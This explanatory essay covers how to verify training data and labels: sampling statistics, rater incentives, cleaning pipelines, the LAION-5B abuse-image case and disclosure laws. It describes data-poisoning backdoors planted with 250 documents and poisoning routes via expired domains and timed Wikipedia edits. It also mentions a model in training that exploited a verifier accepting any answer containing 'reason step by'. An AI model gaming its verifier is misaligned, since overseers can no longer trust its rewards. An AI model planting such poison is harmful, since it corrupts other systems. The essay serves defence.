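Cai and colleagues applied this correction to rewards, and it doesn't depend on how many right answers the checked set contains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind partly because it can withstand such a mismatch. Chen and colleagues prove that it is the less precise of the two corrections when the sample is random. In the example, its standard error is 2.8 points.

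Neither correction helps if the judge's error rates change. The judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers rejected only 17% of a strong model's. Suppose a developer measures the judge's errors on the weak model and then uses the judge on the strong one, 70% of whose answers are right. If the judge accepts every right answer, it accepts 94.9% of the strong model's answers, and the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers this only to 92.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that its own diagnostic checks would not detect a mismatch between the checked answers and the ones the judge marks later. To detect it, the developer would have to check some of the strong model's answers.

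## How much checking is enough?

How many of the strong model's answers a developer would have to check depends on the reason for checking. A hundred random checks can show that errors are uncommon, while finding a few planted documents can take millions of checks. To keep raters careful, a developer needs to check only enough answers that raters expect to lose more than they gain by being careless.

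### Showing that errors are uncommon

Suppose a developer checks 100 random labels and finds no errors. Some of the other labels may still be wrong, because the sample could have been lucky. If a share $p$ of all labels is wrong, the chance that $n$ random labels are all right is $(1-p)^n$. The developer looks for the error rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

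Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For a small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$, or 3% after 100 checks. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit as $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 0.05.

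| Random checks, no errors found | Exact limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The size of the collection doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 checks give the same limit for 10,000 labels as for 10 billion. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical researchers have used the rule since at least 1975 to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

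Zhu and Kang used this kind of limit to test the GPT-5 judge that helped them build their key of wrong answers. They inspected 100 random examples by hand. When they found mistakes, they added a description of the pattern to GPT-5's instructions, reran the judging and drew a new sample. They found no mistakes in the final 100, so they concluded with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate was below 3%.

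The new sample was essential, because a judge will do well on the examples that its instructions were written to fix. But a developer who keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors may get a clean sample by chance. If the judge's error rate stayed at 3%, each sample would have a 4.8% chance of containing no errors, and a developer who drew ten would get at least one clean sample 39% of the time. Zhu and Kang went through only two rounds, so this risk is minor in their case.

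The 3% is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower. Even at 3%, about 380 of the 12,769 problems would have the wrong verdict, which would hardly matter in an experiment where nearly the whole answer key was meant to be wrong. A developer who planned to sell the same data as a correct answer key might want an upper limit below 3%.

If the sample does contain errors, the limit rises. One error in 100 checks puts it at 4.7%, and two put it at 6.2%. When errors are common, estimating the rate is more useful than putting an upper limit on it, but it takes more checks. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the example of a cattle disease that probably affects about 15% of animals. To be 95% sure of an estimate within 3 percentage points of the truth, a vet has to test 545 animals. A developer would need about as many checks to measure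 a 15% error rate in labels with the same precision.

### When 100 checks count for fewer

The rule of three assumes that errors occur independently. Animals in the same herd tend to catch the same diseases, and labels from the same worker tend to be wrong together. Stevenson corrects for this with the formula by which nine language model judges counted as about two independent votes. If a developer checks ten labels from each of ten workers and the errors of any one worker have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 checks count as 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27, independent checks, and the rule's upper limit on the error rate rises from 3% to roughly 11%. Checking one label from each of 100 workers would avoid the problem.

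The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before interpreting a report that they saw none. If a checker notices 80% of wrong labels, 100 checks count as only 80 perfect ones, so the limit is 3.75% instead of 3%. A checker who shares the labellers' mistakes may notice none of them, in which case a sample with no detected errors is not evidence that the labels are correct.

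### Finding a few planted documents

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the collection contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer who reads a random share $f$ of the collection misses any one poisoned document with probability $1-f$, and misses all 250 with probability $(1-f)^{250}$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

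$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx \frac{3}{250} = 1.2\%$$

This is the equation behind the rule of three, with the number of poisoned documents in place of the number of checks. The reviewer has to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take one person about 77 years of eight-hour days at 250 words a minute. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document were that long, the reviewer would have to read only about 1.8 million, but the amount of text would be the same.

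| Bad documents among 260 million | Random documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 26 million (10%) | 29 |
| 2.6 million (1%) | 299 |
| 260,000 (0.1%) | 2,995 |
| 250 (0.0001%) | 3.1 million |

Sampling works well for ordinary errors because the errors it misses are too rare to do much harm. If a few thousand random documents contain no typing mistakes, any mistakes in the rest of the data won't noticeably affect the model. Sampling is less reliable against backdoors, because 250 malicious documents can be enough to install one even if they make up only one in a million.

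Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. A developer using this approach would start from the number of documents needed to create a backdoor, whatever share of the collection that is.

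The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned document. Those in the experiment switched from ordinary text to gibberish, which most readers would notice, although a badly converted web page can look much the same. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten, the share they need to read rises to 12%, or 31 million documents. A planted claim that one company is better than its rival looks like any other opinion, so reading more pages doesn't make it easier to recognise.

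Finding one poisoned document leaves the other 249 in place. A developer might be content to get the number down to 100, since 100 poisoned documents did not work reliably in the experiment, but doing that by reading documents at random would mean reading 60% of the collection. The first find is useful mainly because the developer can then search the whole collection for the same phrase.

Finding one error in a check is a poor guide to how common errors are. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about tests for animal and human diseases. If every test is negative, officials can conclude with a stated confidence that the disease is rarer than the level they designed the survey to detect. One positive test doesn't show that the disease is more common than that level.

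Fine-tuning data are much easier to review because the datasets are smaller. Souly and colleagues used at most 100,000 clean examples in their fine-tuning experiments. If 250 poisoned examples were hidden among that many, a reviewer would have to read only about 1,200 randomly chosen examples, or 1.2%, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example.

### Giving raters a reason to take care

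Checking some answers can also improve the ones that nobody checks. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse a simple scheme for students who grade one another's work. The teacher checks each grade with some probability and rewards the student who gave it according to whether it agrees with the teacher's own. Students receive a fixed reward for unchecked grades, and they don't know in advance which grades the teacher will check.

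The same scheme works for paid raters. Say that careful work costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort per answer and raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and that a correct checked answer earns 2 dollars. On a checked answer, the careful rater expects 1.80 dollars and the careless one 1 dollar, so care is worth 80 cents. The developer has to check a share $p$ large enough to cover the effort:

$$p = \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{gain from care on a checked answer}} = \frac{0.10}{0.80} = 12.5\%$$

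At exactly 12.5% the rater earns the same either way, so the developer should go slightly higher.

Suppose careless raters give 1,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. If the developer checks 125 of the 1,000 and corrects the errors, about 438 wrong answers remain. If the raters know about the checks and the bonus, they give only 100 wrong answers to begin with. At a dollar per check, the checks cost 125 dollars and the bonuses about 225, which together is roughly 88 cents for each additional right answer. Without the bonus, each correction costs 2 dollars.

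The 12.5% depends heavily on the example. A checker who is right only 90% of the time will sometimes mark down a correct answer, which reduces the gain from care to 64 cents and raises the share of answers that must be checked to 15.6%. Raising the bonus tenfold to 20 dollars would reduce the share to 1.25% without changing the average cost of the bonuses. But a rater who judged only ten answers would have about a 12% chance of being checked, and might not take the promise seriously.

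The amount of checking needed depends most on how well a lazy rater can guess. If 80% of the answers contain no mistake, a rater who always reports "no mistake" is right 80% of the time without reading anything. Reading carefully then raises accuracy by only 10 percentage points, worth 20 cents, so the developer has to check half of the answers.

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, reduce this burden by letting the chance of a check depend on what the rater reported. In the example, the developer could check about 8% of the "no mistake" reports and 31% of the "mistake" reports. This gives careful raters enough reason to work:

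- A careful rater earns 22.5 cents per answer on average and spends 10 cents' worth of effort, which leaves 12.5.
- A rater who always reports "no mistake" is usually right but seldom gets a check, and earns 12.5 cents.
- A rater who always reports "mistake" gets more checks but is usually wrong, and also earns 12.5 cents.

The developer now checks about 14% of the careful raters' answers instead of 50%. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the best scheme of this kind requires less checking than a fixed rate when there are two possible grades. When several people rate the same answer, the best scheme sometimes requires the developer to ignore a checker's verdict when paying one of the raters, even though the verdict is already available, to keep the total number of checks down.

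### Does paying for agreement reduce the number of checks?

Developers can pay raters for unchecked answers by comparing the raters' reports, a method called peer prediction. Gao and colleagues found that this can increase the number of checks a developer needs, because raters can agree with little effort, as the essay graders did on length.

In the same example, let half the answers be faulty again, and let unchecked answers earn 50 cents whenever two raters' reports match. If everyone judges by length, the reports always match, although length reveals nothing about quality. One rater who starts reading carefully will match the others only half the time and lose 25 cents per unchecked answer. The checks must now make up for this loss as well as for the effort:

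$$0.80\,p - 0.10 = 0.25\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 1/3$. If all the raters switched to careful work at the same time, they would match 82% of the time and lose less, but the developer would still have to check more than under the fixed payment.

| Pay for unchecked answers | Purpose of the checks | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Make careful work pay, whatever other raters do | 12.5% |
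| 50 cents for matching | Make careful work by everyone pay better than judging by length | 21% |
| 50 cents for matching | Make it pay for one rater to stop judging by length | 33% |

Some methods work without advance knowledge of how raters' observations are related. Gao and colleagues prove that adding any such method they knew of does not reduce the required share of checks, as long as every rater would earn more from the lazy way of agreeing than from honesty if there were no checks and honest work took no effort.

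Other researchers had found that peer prediction could motivate raters about as well as checking 20% of their work. In *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the contradiction. They scored each peer prediction method by the share of tasks a developer would have to check to motivate raters equally well, from 0 (no tasks) to 1 (every task).

One simulation had 50 raters each label 50 of 500 items, with error patterns taken from real crowd workers. When raters made a moderate effort, paying them for matching reports was as useful as checking more than 60% of the items. More elaborate methods were as useful as checking slightly less than 50%. When raters made little effort, all the methods were much less useful, because the other raters' reports were too noisy to serve as a standard.

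Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement with Gao and colleagues to three assumptions:

- Gao and colleagues add up pay item by item, while the simulated raters compete for prizes according to their rank. Competition usually motivates more effort for the same money.
- Gao and colleagues fix the size of the reward. A larger reward reduces the number of checks needed, so the minimum share has little meaning by itself.
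- In Gao and colleagues' model, lazy raters all see the same easy feature and agree perfectly. In the simulation, lazy raters answer at random and rarely agree.

The last difference seems the most important for language models. Xu and colleagues argue that Gao's condition practically amounts to assuming that peer prediction is worthless, but they accept that easy features exist in real work. Their example is that raters can judge how authoritative a chatbot answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true. Gao's warning probably applies to ratings of that kind. Where raters have no shared shortcut, peer prediction might well replace many checks.

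### Choosing what to check

Random checks are the right way to measure an error rate, but they find few errors. A developer who wants to correct errors should look where they are likely to be, for example where raters disagree with each other or with a model. In the set of 10,000 small photographs, people checked 275 flagged images and found 54 errors. On average, checking 275 random images would have found one or two of those 54.

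Checking only suspicious examples leaves the error rate among the others unknown, so it is usually better to divide the checks. Take 10,000 labels. Raters disagreed about 1,000 of them, and 20% of those are wrong. Among the other 9,000, 1% are wrong. The developer can afford 200 checks:

| Where the 200 checks go | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
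| All at random | 6 | 1.2 points |
| All on disputed labels | 40 | No estimate for the other 9,000 |
| 100 on disputed labels, 100 on the others | 21 | 1.0 point |

The divided sample finds more than three times as many errors as the random one. It also measures the overall error rate slightly better if the developer weights each group by its size. Stevenson notes that sampling each group separately is more precise when the groups differ a lot from each other and the items within each group are similar.

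Some errors also affect more rewards than others. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each question in each of three passes through the data, so each entry in the answer key affected 48 rewards. The rule that compared answers with the key affected all of the roughly 613,000 rewards. A developer should therefore test the rule first, on a few dozen answers already known to be right or wrong. Zhu and Kang consider errors in such rules fairly easy to fix and wrong entries in the key the more persistent problem, since each entry needs its own correction.

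During reinforcement learning, the answers with the highest rewards deserve extra checks. They have the most influence on what the model does next, and if the model has found a weakness in its verifier, these answers will reveal it. A random sample of answers from the start of training would have revealed little wrong with one verifier that accepted any answer containing "reason step by".

The amount of checking should also depend on how much a mistake could harm users. Even if wrong film review labels and wrong drug doses are equally likely and have the same influence on training, a developer should check the doses first.

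### Labelling again or buying new examples

A developer can spend money for more labels on labeling old examples again or on labeling new ones. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found in *Get Another Label?* that repeated labels can improve a model, though not always. Repeated labeling is more attractive when new examples cost money to obtain, and it works better on carefully chosen examples than on all of them.

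The formula for random label noise shows why the cost of examples matters. An example whose label is wrong with probability $\eta$ is worth $(1-2\eta)^2$ of a clean one. If each worker is right 80% of the time, an example with one label is worth 0.36 of a clean example. The majority vote of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the example's worth to 0.63.

Three labels therefore cost three times as much as one but add less than twice the value. If new examples are free, like photographs from the web, the developer should label each one once. If an example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, as a medical scan surely does, three labels per example are better value. If workers are right only 60% of the time, three labels are better value once an example costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label.

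This calculation covers only random errors. Mistakes that all the workers share call for an independent check instead.

### Comparing the cost of a check with the harm it prevents

A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

$$\text{cost of the check} < \text{chance of an error} \times \text{chance that the check catches it} \times \text{harm if it stays}$$

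If a check costs 50 cents, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the errors, checking a label is worthwhile when an uncorrected error would cost more than about $11. Few errors in a large training set would cost that much individually, but an error in a small test set might, because developers use the test set to choose between models.

The calculation is different when a check informs a decision about a whole batch. Suppose nine in ten of a supplier's batches contain no errors, and the tenth is bad, with 10% of its labels wrong. Training on a bad batch would waste $100,000, and each check costs $5. The developer rejects a batch if any check finds an error.

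| Checks | Cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 150 dollars | 9,576 dollars |
| Next 30 | 150 dollars | 406 dollars |
| Next 30 | 150 dollars | 17 dollars |

The developer should stop after about 60 checks. By then, they would almost certainly have found an error in a bad batch, so further checks add little. None of the checks would be worth doing if the developer intended to train on the batch regardless of the results.

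By the same rule, random reading is much less worthwhile for finding 250 poisoned documents. Reading a 1,000-token document takes about three minutes, which costs a dollar at 20 dollars an hour. If the collection is poisoned, the chance that a randomly chosen document is one of the 250 is about one in a million. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance of poisoning, reading that document is worth a dollar only if the backdoor would cost more than about 100 million dollars. Even that figure assumes that finding one poisoned document would lead the developer to the rest.

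Searching every document with a program can take far less human time than reading documents at random. If the program caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would flag about 260,000 documents. A person could read those in a twelfth of the time, or the developer could delete them all and lose 0.1% of the data. But whoever writes the program must first know what a poisoned document looks like.

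## What do developers check, and what does the law require?

Developers already run programs over every pretraining document, but most of these programs look for repeated, badly written or offensive text. Companies with closed models publish only an outline of this work, while researchers who build open models often describe each step.

### Cleaning text for an open model

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes the data for Tucano 2, a family of open-source language models for Portuguese. Its developers started from ready-made collections on Hugging Face, a website where people share data and models, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Choosing sources checks where data comes from, but only loosely, since anyone can publish a page that ends up in Common Crawl. The developers also expected the ready-made collections to overlap heavily, so they aren't separate evidence.

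The next step removes duplicates. Tucano 2's developers used MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two documents overlap. Suppose two pages each contain 900 different five-word phrases and share 800 of them, so there are 1,000 different phrases in all. The program gives every phrase a random number and finds the phrase with the lowest number on each page. The pages match if the lowest-numbered of all 1,000 phrases is one of the 800 they share, which has an 80% chance of happening. If the program repeats this with 100 different numberings, the pages will match in about 80 of them. It can then compare millions of pages by storing 100 numbers for each.

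Removing copies stops a falsehood from counting once for every site that copied it, but it doesn't test whether the text is true. If a 900-word news story gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening and a corrected version changes only that word, five phrases on each page differ. The pages overlap by about 99%, so the program will delete one of them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of another language model choose which copy of a document to keep. They compare copies by source ranking, then by document quality, and settle ties by a fixed rule. The ranking adds a crude check of origin, so the corrected story is kept if it comes from the higher-ranked site.

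Developers then filter documents for quality. Tucano 2's developers had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rate documents for educational value and toxicity, and they compared candidate filter models on 20,000 held-out examples. Qwen's ratings probably served as the correct answers in that comparison, in which case a high score shows only that a filter agrees with Qwen. A model rating a page's educational value may notice a glaring error, but it has no source to check the page's claims against.

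The quality filter in *PLLuM* (2025), a report on Polish language models, is simpler. People labelled documents as good or bad, and a classifier was trained to predict their labels from statistics on characters, words and sentences. It matched the human labels on 96% of the documents kept back for testing. These statistics are almost the same for a page that names Canberra as the capital of Australia and one that names Sydney, so the filter scores only the writing. Filters like these help explain why planted posts got through the Dolma 3 recipe nearly as often as ordinary ones.

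The last step removes test questions from the training data, so that a model can't score well by remembering them. Beam's developers split every test item into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and delete a training document if it contains at least 30% of them. A question of 50 tokens has 38 such runs, so a document is deleted if it contains 12 of them, for example by copying 24 tokens in a row. Changing one token in every 13 would defeat the check. The check doesn't test truth, origin or writing quality, so it deletes a matching page whether its answer to the question is right or wrong.

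### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI published its most detailed recent account of its training data, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because European law required it. OpenAI released the model in September, and its text training data contain more than 10 trillion tokens.

OpenAI's summary lists quality filtering, removal of duplicates and safety filtering. OpenAI may use keyword rules, lists of known files and classifiers to find illegal material. It also consults an American government list of markets known for piracy when deciding which websites to leave out. The summary doesn't mention any check on whether the text is true. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's optional box for other information about data processing.

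The summary gives more detail about synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that wrote some of it, so outsiders could at least test those for unwanted traits. OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. Subliminal learning occurs mainly between models with the same starting point, so the risk is probably lower for Astra, which is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model.

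### Quality control for human ratings

Companies disclose less about how they check the people who rate answers. Anthropic says in a notice on model training that human reviewers judge answers by criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. OpenAI's summary mentions data that its vendors created and examples of real office work that experienced professionals supplied, but not how anyone checked them.

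The usual check in crowd work is the gold question, whose answer the company already knows. The company mixes a few of these in with the ordinary questions without telling raters which they are. Suppose a rater answers ten yes-or-no gold questions and must get at least eight right. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, and one who guesses at random passes 5% of the time, so the test removes most guessers. But a rater who pastes every question into a chatbot that is also right 90% of the time will pass as often as the careful rater and will repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

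Gold questions need known correct answers, so for matters of taste a company can only compare raters with one another or with its own staff. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues picked contractors partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, and the contractors later agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This screening gives consistent ratings, but it also passes on any bias the researchers have.

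A second reviewer can catch lapses if they don't see the first rating. But a second reviewer who also likes flattery will miss what the first one missed, as OpenAI's checks did before the GPT-4o update.

### The LAION-5B data set

Outsiders could inspect all of LAION-5B, a collection that the nonprofit LAION built from Common Crawl. It contains about 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption, but not the images themselves. LAION kept a pair only if another model rated the caption a good enough match for the image, which is closer to a test of truth than any check in the text pipelines. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, although LAION had warned that harmful content might remain and advised against using the collection for finished products.

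In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that it contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He needed a ground truth that came from neither LAION nor the websites, and he got it from databases of known illegal images that child-protection organisations maintain. He searched in four ways:

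1. He compared cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A match means that the two files are identical.
2. He compared perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses an image, so they also find altered copies.
3. He looked for images that closely resembled the ones already found.
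4. He used classifiers to suggest further candidates, which outside parties then checked.

According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. The researchers did not look at the images themselves.

LAION (2023) withdrew the collection on the day it learned of the report's contents, and said it had used its own filters before release. After an eight-month review, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version. It had compared its links with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with Thiel's list. It removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel had found still working.

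The 2,236 matched links are about one in every 2.6 million. Someone checking images at random would have had to look at nearly 8 million for a 95% chance of seeing one, so checking against lists of known cases worked far better. But a single list can miss many cases. The Canadian centre's list matched 1,129 links and the Internet Watch Foundation's matched 18, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 were only on Thiel's. LAION compared exact hashes, which miss resized copies, and this may be why the other two lists matched so many fewer links. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but that limit covers only images that somebody had already reported.

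LAION's classifier had given nearly all of these images a score above 0.95 for sexual content, but most sexual images are legal, and the classifier couldn't pick out the illegal ones. For the new version, LAION removed the roughly 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 and also had a suspicious caption. That was about 29,000 pairs for each known illegal link, but only 1.1% of the collection. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommended that other developers get hash lists from expert organisations.

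Withdrawing the collection did not change the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained. Thiel blamed competition, saying that many projects had been "effectively rushed to market" (Fortune, 2023). LAION replied that open collections are safer because anyone can examine them. Both points seem right, since a more cautious release would have given fewer people the links, but Thiel could not have examined a secret collection containing them.

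### Records of where data came from

LAION could match its links without opening them because it had computed hashes of all the images in early 2023 to prevent poisoning. Its collection is a list of links, so someone can buy an expired web address and replace the image there after LAION has listed it.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) describes this attack. The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Enough addresses to poison a collection often cost about $1,000, and for one set of 700 million images they cost $60. Wikipedia has a related weakness because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied and, by one analysis, could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

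The guidance recommends a chain of records:

1. The person who compiles a collection computes a hash of each item and publishes it with the list.
2. Whoever downloads an item computes the hash again and discards the item if the two differ.
3. Anyone who changes the data adds a signed entry to a log that nobody can rewrite.

A matching hash proves that an item hasn't changed since somebody recorded it, but not that the item was true. The records are still useful when a source becomes unreliable. For example, if a developer learns that a health website has a new owner who sells useless supplements, they can use the records to find the pages collected from it after the sale.

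Ordinary web pages change constantly and have no original version to compare against, so NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes attacks harder, but a popular myth would easily pass the test.

The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when those are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues published their 250-document experiment, which makes that advice look weaker.

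NSA acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they cannot check. This guidance is voluntary, as is the AI risk management framework it builds on, from the US standards institute, NIST. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review the guidance.

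### Rules in Europe and California

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in October 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Some verification, by the developer's own methods, and documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Protection against data poisoning |
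| EU summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models | Applies now | Disclosure |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | In force since January 2026, under challenge in court | Disclosure |
| NSA and CISA guidance | Mainly organisations that use AI | Voluntary | Recommends verification and records of origin |

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include programs that screen job applicants and the safety components of some products. Article 10 requires their developers to establish where data came from and how they were collected, according to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a newspaper article on data poisoning. The text adopted in 2024 also requires the data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". No other rule in the table comes as close to requiring true data, but the qualification would let a developer argue that a few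 hundred random checks were the best possible. For ordinary errors, that might well be a fair argument.

Article 15 requires systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. No known test can show that a large language model has no backdoor, so developers will probably have to cite their precautions instead.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, the European federation of leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

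One of those duties is to publish a summary of the training data, as OpenAI did for Astra. The form covers the size of the data in broad bands, the large public data sets, the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), any use of customers' data or synthetic data, and the measures against illegal content, but it has no question about accuracy.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve items. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists these items, which include the sources or owners of the data sets, the number and type of data points, any cleaning and its purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data. A developer must therefore state whether it cleaned the data, but not whether the cleaning worked. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers cleaning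 in one sentence, which mentions "a variety of techniques". Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, arguing, among other things, that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed.

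### Can outsiders check a summary?

California's legislators wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems and decide how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports the law in court. Its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control.

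LAION-5B is good evidence that outsiders can find problems when they have the data. But Thiel had every link in the data set, and the summaries contain no such list. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any data sets in its first California disclosure. For Astra, OpenAI names one, Common Crawl, which contains billions of pages. The European form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI describes types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. Nobody could use those descriptions to check for known illegal images or to look for pages that praise one company over its rival.

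The summaries do allow a few smaller checks. In its California summary, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. In the European one, collection of crawled data begins around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may be that of old archived pages, but neither summary explains it, so an outsider can notice the mismatch but can't resolve it.

Besides exposing trade secrets, a full list of websites would show attackers where to plant text, and it would be most useful to them if the developer planned to visit the same sites again. Developers could avoid both problems by publishing how well their filters work instead. NSA recommends that they describe their filtering methods and give evidence, such as test results, that the methods are effective. A developer could plant 1,000 known falsehoods in a copy of its data, run the usual filters and report how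 many survived. Neither the European form nor the California law requires such a figure.
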